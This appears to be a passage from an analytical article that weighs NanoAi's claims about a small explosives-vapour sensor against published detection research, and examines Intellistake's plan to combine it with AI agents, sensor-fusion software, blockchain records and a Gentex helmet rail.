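Many explosives give off little vapour, so most field screening collects solid residue on a swab instead. An ion mobility spectrometer or similar machine then heats the swab to release vapour. Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security equipment, advertises a desktop detector that analyses a swab within several seconds. A one-microgram speck of RDX contains as much of the explosive as about 22,000 litres of saturated air, so swabbing an object has a large advantage over sampling the air around it.

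Swabbing has its own weakness in that the operator has to choose where to wipe. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology for explosives trace detection* notes that this takes some intuition. The residue is typically less than a milligram and hard to see.

PNNL has published some of the strongest evidence that vapour detection can work from a distance. Nims, Denis and colleagues (2024), in *Standoff trace explosives vapor detection at meter distances*, detected RDX vapour from a saturated source up to 2.5 metres away. The range was up to 0.5 metres for residues of RDX and nitroglycerin, which are closer to what a contaminated bag would carry. The laboratory's publicity about detection from "more than eight feet away" matches only the result for the saturated source.

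The PNNL sampler collects air for 5 to 10 seconds and passes it through a filter that traps the vapour. The molecules then travel along a tube about two feet long, where they have seconds rather than milliseconds to gain an electric charge, before a mass spectrometer identifies them by mass. The system can detect less than 10 parts per quadrillion. In ten seconds, the sampler would draw air from only about 23 centimetres around it, so currents in the room must have carried the RDX most of the way. Nims and colleagues detected vapour upstream and downstream of the source, and expect that allowing for air movement could extend the range.

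| Detector | What it detected | Distance | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuctech desktop detector | Residue on a swab | Contact | Several seconds |
| PNNL system | RDX vapour from a saturated source | Up to 2.5 m | 5 to 10 seconds to collect air |
| PNNL system | RDX or nitroglycerin residue | Up to 0.5 m | 5 to 10 seconds to collect air |
| NanoAi sensor | Unnamed explosive, quantity undisclosed | 3.05 m | 0.80 seconds |

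On these figures, NanoAi's small sensor worked from about 20% farther away than PNNL's laboratory system, in a fraction of the time. This would be an extraordinary advance if Threat 001 releases as little vapour as RDX and the air was still, but the transport calculation suggests that the detection could not have come from vapour under those conditions. The result would be far more ordinary if the explosive was volatile and a fan was running.

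Small chips can detect explosive vapour, so the size of NanoAi's sensor is no reason to dismiss it. *Detection of Nitroaromatic Explosives in Air by Amino-Functionalized Carbon Nanotubes* reports sensors that reacted to saturated TNT and DNT vapour within a few seconds and took tens of seconds to recover. Fernando Patolsky of Tel Aviv University devised a chip that its promoters rate above a sniffer dog, according to *Nano-sized chip "sniffs out" explosives far better than trained dogs*. But such a chip responds to the vapour around it, so it still needs moving air to bring vapour from across a room.

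The developers of a rival detector tested in the same month disclosed more detail than NanoAi did. *MineReader detector sniffs out explosives without the middleman* (Szondy, 2026) reports a trial in Brisbane by the company MRead and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. Their detector uses magnetic resonance, in which radio waves prompt a distinctive signal from the explosive itself, and it located 50 grams of RDX up to 13 centimetres deep. Its range is much shorter than NanoAi's, but MRead and CSIRO disclosed the explosive, the quantity and the depth.

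### What detector trials normally measure

In slides for a university workshop, NanoEngineering Corporation listed four measures of an explosives sensor's performance: the range of threats it can detect, its ability to tell them from harmless substances, its limit of detection and its response time. The company put the desired response time in aviation security at about two seconds, and NanoAi's 0.80 seconds would meet that. NanoEngineering also reported that the US Department of Homeland Security wanted a sensor to cover 500 substances. NanoAi has announced a result for one substance, and Intellistake has given no figures for the limit of detection or for how well the sensor tells threats from harmless substances.

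Standard trials include blanks because detection counts like NanoAi's are hard to interpret without them. ASTM International, which publishes technical standards, has a test method for estimating the limit of detection of swab-based machines. At that limit, the machine must usually sound an alarm when the substance is present and usually stay silent on a clean swab. A standoff trial would also need to fix the distance and airflow.

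Tests with real explosives are slow and expensive. NIST, the US standards agency, says this about X-ray screening and argues that common standards can reduce the need for such tests and give manufacturers and buyers a shared way to compare equipment. NanoAi could run many of its blank trials cheaply because they require no explosive.

A detector can be tested independently without making its weaknesses public. The US Transportation Security Laboratory, part of the Department of Homeland Security, tested a portable trace detector called the XD-2i and made the full report available only to recognized government and military agencies, according to Government Technology. Intellistake does not appear to have announced any outside laboratory test of NanoAi's explosives sensor.

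## The plan to join the sensor to software and a military helmet

Even if NanoAi's sensors passed an outside test, their readings would still have to reach the people who must act on them. Intellistake wants to make that possible by connecting the sensors to its own software and selling the two together as a "sensor-to-decision" system. NanoAi also hopes to fit its sensor to a military helmet from Gentex.

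### What each company would supply

Intellistake would contribute AI agents, retrieval-augmented generation, data pipelines and experience with software that businesses rent online, according to Pulse 2.0. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as checking records and then drafting a message. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a chosen set of documents and gives the relevant passages to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. A data pipeline collects data, converts it to a common format and sends it where it is needed.

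If a soldier's helmet sensor picked up a possible explosive near a parked van, the sensor's own software would recognize the signal and warn the soldier. The pipeline would then add the time, location and sensor's identity, and send the reading to a command post. Fusion software would compare it with readings from other sensors nearby. A retrieval system could find the unit's rules for a suspected car bomb and any earlier alarms on that street. An agent could put all this into a short message to an officer, who would decide whether to close the road or send a robot. The system would also store a tamper-resistant record of the reading.

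The soldier's warning is the most urgent step and should not depend on Intellistake, because a language model can take several seconds to write an answer and a patrol may have no connection to a distant computer. The retrieval system and the agent would be more useful to the officer, who has minutes rather than seconds and may not remember every procedure.

NanoAi claims to have some of the software already. Thomas lists machine learning, real-time processing, geolocation (recording where each sensor is) and triangulation (estimating where a threat is from several sensors). Gentex's (2025) announcement of NanoAi's helmet licence also described a system that sends results to operators in the field and their task force at the same time. If all this works, Intellistake would mainly be adding the agents, links to other makers' sensors, and fleet management, which means keeping track of many devices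 and their condition. Fleet management could be valuable, since the readings of the 2022 breath sensor drifted with use.

### Updating the sensor in the field

On October 29, Intellistake (2026) reported that NanoAi's sensor had identified a second explosive at a distance with no change to the hardware. NanoAi is building a library of threat "fingerprints", presumably the patterns that different substances produce in the sensor's signal. The company could eventually add a threat to sensors already in use by sending them a new fingerprint, much as antivirus companies send out descriptions of new viruses.

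This would be an advantage if it worked, because bomb-makers can change their ingredients faster than armies replace equipment. But software can only recognize a signal that the sensor produces. In the university group's 2020 study, one of the three coatings gave no significant response to DNT, which a software update could not have fixed.

A larger library also gives the software more chances to make a false match. Suppose each fingerprint has a 0.01% chance of wrongly matching a harmless sample, independently of the others. With 500 fingerprints, the number of substances that US Homeland Security reportedly wanted a sensor to cover, the chance of at least one false match is:

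1 − (1 − 0.0001)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

NanoAi would therefore need to repeat its false-alarm tests as the library grew, even if the hardware stayed the same.

### When two sensors agree

Combining sensors is the most promising way for software to reduce false alarms. If two sensors each wrongly flag 10% of harmless bags, and their errors are independent, sounding an alarm only when both flag a bag reduces the false-alarm rate to 1% (10% × 10%).

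Two vapour sensors sampling the same air are unlikely to make independent errors. Perfume that sets off one may well set off the other. Suppose half of each sensor's false alarms come from substances that trigger both. Those substances would make both sensors flag 500 of the 10,000 bags. Each sensor would flag another 500 at random among the remaining 9,500, and about 26 of those bags would be flagged by both. The system would flag about 526 bags in total, more than five times as many as if the errors were independent.

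In general, if each sensor has a false-alarm rate p and a share s of its false alarms has a common cause, the joint rate is:

sp + (p − sp)² / (1 − sp)

With p at 10%, this gives:

| Share of false alarms with a common cause | Harmless bags that both sensors flag, out of 10,000 | Joint false-alarm rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 1.0% |
| 25% | 308 | 3.1% |
| 50% | 526 | 5.3% |
| 75% | 757 | 7.6% |
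| All | 1,000 | 10.0% |

Requiring both sensors to agree also means missing more explosives. If each sensor detects 90% of them and their misses are independent, both will detect only 81%. Sounding an alarm when either sensor responds would raise detection to 99%, but with independent errors it would also flag 19% of harmless bags. Good fusion software can do better than either rule by weighing each signal's strength and each sensor's past reliability, but it needs test data to set those weights.

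Combining different kinds of sensor would help. Perfume that confuses a vapour sensor shouldn't affect an X-ray machine, so their errors are more likely to be independent. Micklich's plan to stack several chips in one device could help tell substances apart, but the chips would still sample the same air. NanoAi could measure how often the chips fail together by running harmless samples past all of them at once.

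Triangulation is also harder with vapour than with sound or radio waves, which travel at known speeds. Vapour follows the wind and swirls around buildings, so the strongest reading may not come from the sensor closest to the bomb. The software would need wind measurements as well as sensor positions, and even then it might only narrow the search to an area upwind.

### What a tamper-resistant record can prove

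Intellistake proposes using a blockchain to help police and armies show that nobody has altered a reading. One common method is to compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the data, and store it on a blockchain. An investigator can later compute the hash again from the reading and check that it matches the stored one.

A match shows that the reading has not changed since the system recorded it, but the reading may still have been wrong. If exhaust fumes set off the sensor, the blockchain will preserve a false alarm. It also cannot show whether someone held the sensor over the wrong bag or changed its clock beforehand. A court would probably want to know when the sensor was last calibrated, which software version it was running and how often it gives false alarms.

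An ordinary digitally signed log, with copies at several agencies, could serve much of the same purpose as a blockchain. A blockchain is most useful when the people relying on the record do not trust any one organization to keep it. For example, a defence lawyer might not want the police to control the only record of a drug detection. Intellistake's experience running a validator shows that it can operate part of a blockchain network, but a validator does not interpret sensor readings.

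NanoAi could use such a record now in its own laboratory. If it registered a fixed number of trials in advance, including blanks, and recorded every outcome, outsiders could check that it had not left out the failures. That would make a count like "2,000-plus" successes much more informative.

### What Intellistake has built so far

Intellistake's software has been for office use. In August 2025 the company was still developing IntelliScope, its first AI product. Its February 2026 contract with PowerBank, a solar-energy developer, covered a version of IntelliScope for internal business analysis and an agent for PowerBank's website that answers questions using public company information. Intellistake launched the agent in April and has since delivered IntelliScope, according to BriefGlance's *Intellistake Deploys AI Platform on Sovereign Infrastructure for PowerBank*.

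This experience would help with the retrieval step in the van example. Finding the right passage in a company filing is similar to finding the right evacuation procedure, and neither system should produce made-up answers. In an update on the contract, Intellistake described testing inside PowerBank before the website agent went live, which is sensible for military software too. But the contract does not show that Intellistake can process chemical signals, combine sensors or build software that keeps working when a patrol loses its connection.

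The computers that Intellistake has reserved from Singularity Compute are in Sweden, and a Swiss company runs them. Intellistake promoted this as a way to keep customers' data beyond the reach of the CLOUD Act, a US law that can require technology companies to hand over data they hold abroad. The release mentions finance and health care as suitable uses, but not defence.

That selling point could be a drawback with the US military. American defence contracts generally require contractors that store government data in the cloud to keep it on US territory unless the contracting officer agrees otherwise. Intellistake could rent suitable computers in the United States, but it would have to meet the Pentagon's security rules. The Swedish machines might still be useful for developing software or serving European customers.

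The company also has few employees. Google Finance lists eight and Morningstar lists 17. Intellistake has named a vice-president of technology and development, Liam Harpur, but does not appear to have announced any specialists in sensors or military software, or a customer for either. In October, Dussault and Micklich met what Intellistake (2026) called "prospective" defence customers at the US Army's largest annual meeting with industry.

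### Is the software really missing?

BetaKit reports that Intellistake justifies the deal by saying most operators lack software to combine data from their sensors. Thomas repeats this as a fact about the defence sector. The claim is too strong, because several products and standards already combine sensor data.

Anduril, an American defence company, sells Lattice, a command-and-control platform it describes as "sensor-agnostic", meaning it can work with many makers' sensors. In September 2026 Anduril agreed to explore connecting Lattice to Origin's drone interceptor, according to a release carried by Soldier Systems Daily (2026). Palantir's Maven Smart System combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence, and an October notice in Soldier Systems Daily (2026) lists it among the Pentagon's current digital programmes. US forces also use the Tactical Assault Kit (TAK), which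 puts a shared map on phones and tablets and lets developers add plug-ins.

Britain's defence ministry has gone further towards making sensors interchangeable. Its SAPIENT architecture lets sensors from different manufacturers join one network and combines their data automatically, according to sUAS News' *From UK prototype to Nato standard* (2026). The ministry promotes SAPIENT mainly for defence against drones. An open standard like this could help NanoAi by letting it connect its sensor without building a whole platform, but it would give customers less reason to buy Intellistake's platform.

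A weaker version of the claim still has some support. NATO DIANA's *TACTIQL*, a supplier's description of its product on the site of NATO's startup accelerator, reports that operators must relay some sensor data by voice or retype it because the formats differ. IO+'s *Four defense startups turning battlefield data into decisions* describes officials from NATO countries piecing together dozens of disconnected feeds. Suppliers have an interest in making the problem sound serious, but armies could plausibly own good fusion software and still have many devices that don't connect to it.

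These suppliers are also potential competitors. IO+ reports that the Spanish company XRF has built software that creates one picture from different countries' command systems. In Finland, the explosives maker FORCIT is working with NestAI to connect sensors and cameras in a single network, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *FORCIT and NestAI in AI collaboration for A2AD*.

Chemical sensors may be a better opening for Intellistake. Software built mainly for cameras and radar may handle vapour poorly, because a vapour sensor detects only that something is in the surrounding air and does not show where the source is. The US military has long had the Joint Warning and Reporting Network for sharing warnings of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, but it was built for threats such as nerve gas, not for finding a bomb in a van. It is unclear how well Lattice, Maven or TAK would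 handle an explosives sensor.

A small company would probably do better to build an adapter than a rival platform. The adapter could translate NanoAi's readings for Lattice or TAK and add a wind model to help find the source. It would be a much smaller product than Intellistake describes, but customers could use it without replacing their software.

### The Gentex helmet rail

NanoAi's most concrete link to a military product is RAILINK, a powered rail for Gentex's Ops-Core helmets. A central power unit on the helmet powers accessories such as cameras, displays and sensors, and the rail carries data between them. NanoAi's sensor could therefore run without its own battery and send warnings to a display the soldier already wears.

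Gentex (2024) opened RAILINK to other companies in January 2024. Firms it accepts pay no royalties to use its patents and the technical documents needed to connect an accessory. In June 2025 Gentex announced licences for NanoAi and nine other companies, including MOHOC, which makes helmet cameras, and Advanced Material and Devices, which makes blast sensors. By October 13, 2026, NanoAi had received the full rail system and begun hands-on work. Intellistake expects NanoAi to work directly with Gentex's engineers over the coming months and to keep the licence after the sale.

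The licence allows NanoAi to build an accessory, but as Sterling points out, it is not a purchase order. The announcement does not commit Gentex to buy the accessory or put it on sale. Free licences cost Gentex little, and it benefits if even a few of the ten companies make the rail more useful. In its August 11 release, Intellistake listed "the possibility of customer contracts, including with Gentex Corporation" among its assumptions about the future.

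In July 2026 the US Army gave Gentex a five-year contract to supply helicopter helmets, according to *US Army awards Gentex five-year contract for helicopter helmet systems* (Singsit, 2026). In August, Gentex announced a contract to equip 20 NATO countries. Neither announcement appears to involve NanoAi, and no company or government seems to have announced an order for NanoAi's sensor by early December.

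Gentex is also working with Anduril on EagleEye, an AI system for soldiers' helmets that Anduril builds around Lattice. The two companies expanded their partnership in October 2025. The partnership could help NanoAi, because a sensor that works with both RAILINK and Lattice could reach more soldiers. It is less encouraging for Intellistake, because Gentex already has a much larger software partner.

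The helmet would be a difficult place for the sensor. In the October laboratory test, the sensor could measure the background air before the target arrived, but the air around a walking soldier changes constantly. The wearer also breathes out just below the sensor. Soldiers carry ammunition, one of the things NanoAi says its technology can detect, so the software would have to filter out the wearer's own ammunition and the residue from firing it without missing similar chemicals nearby. Checking against a second soldier's sensor might not help, because that soldier would also be carrying ammunition.
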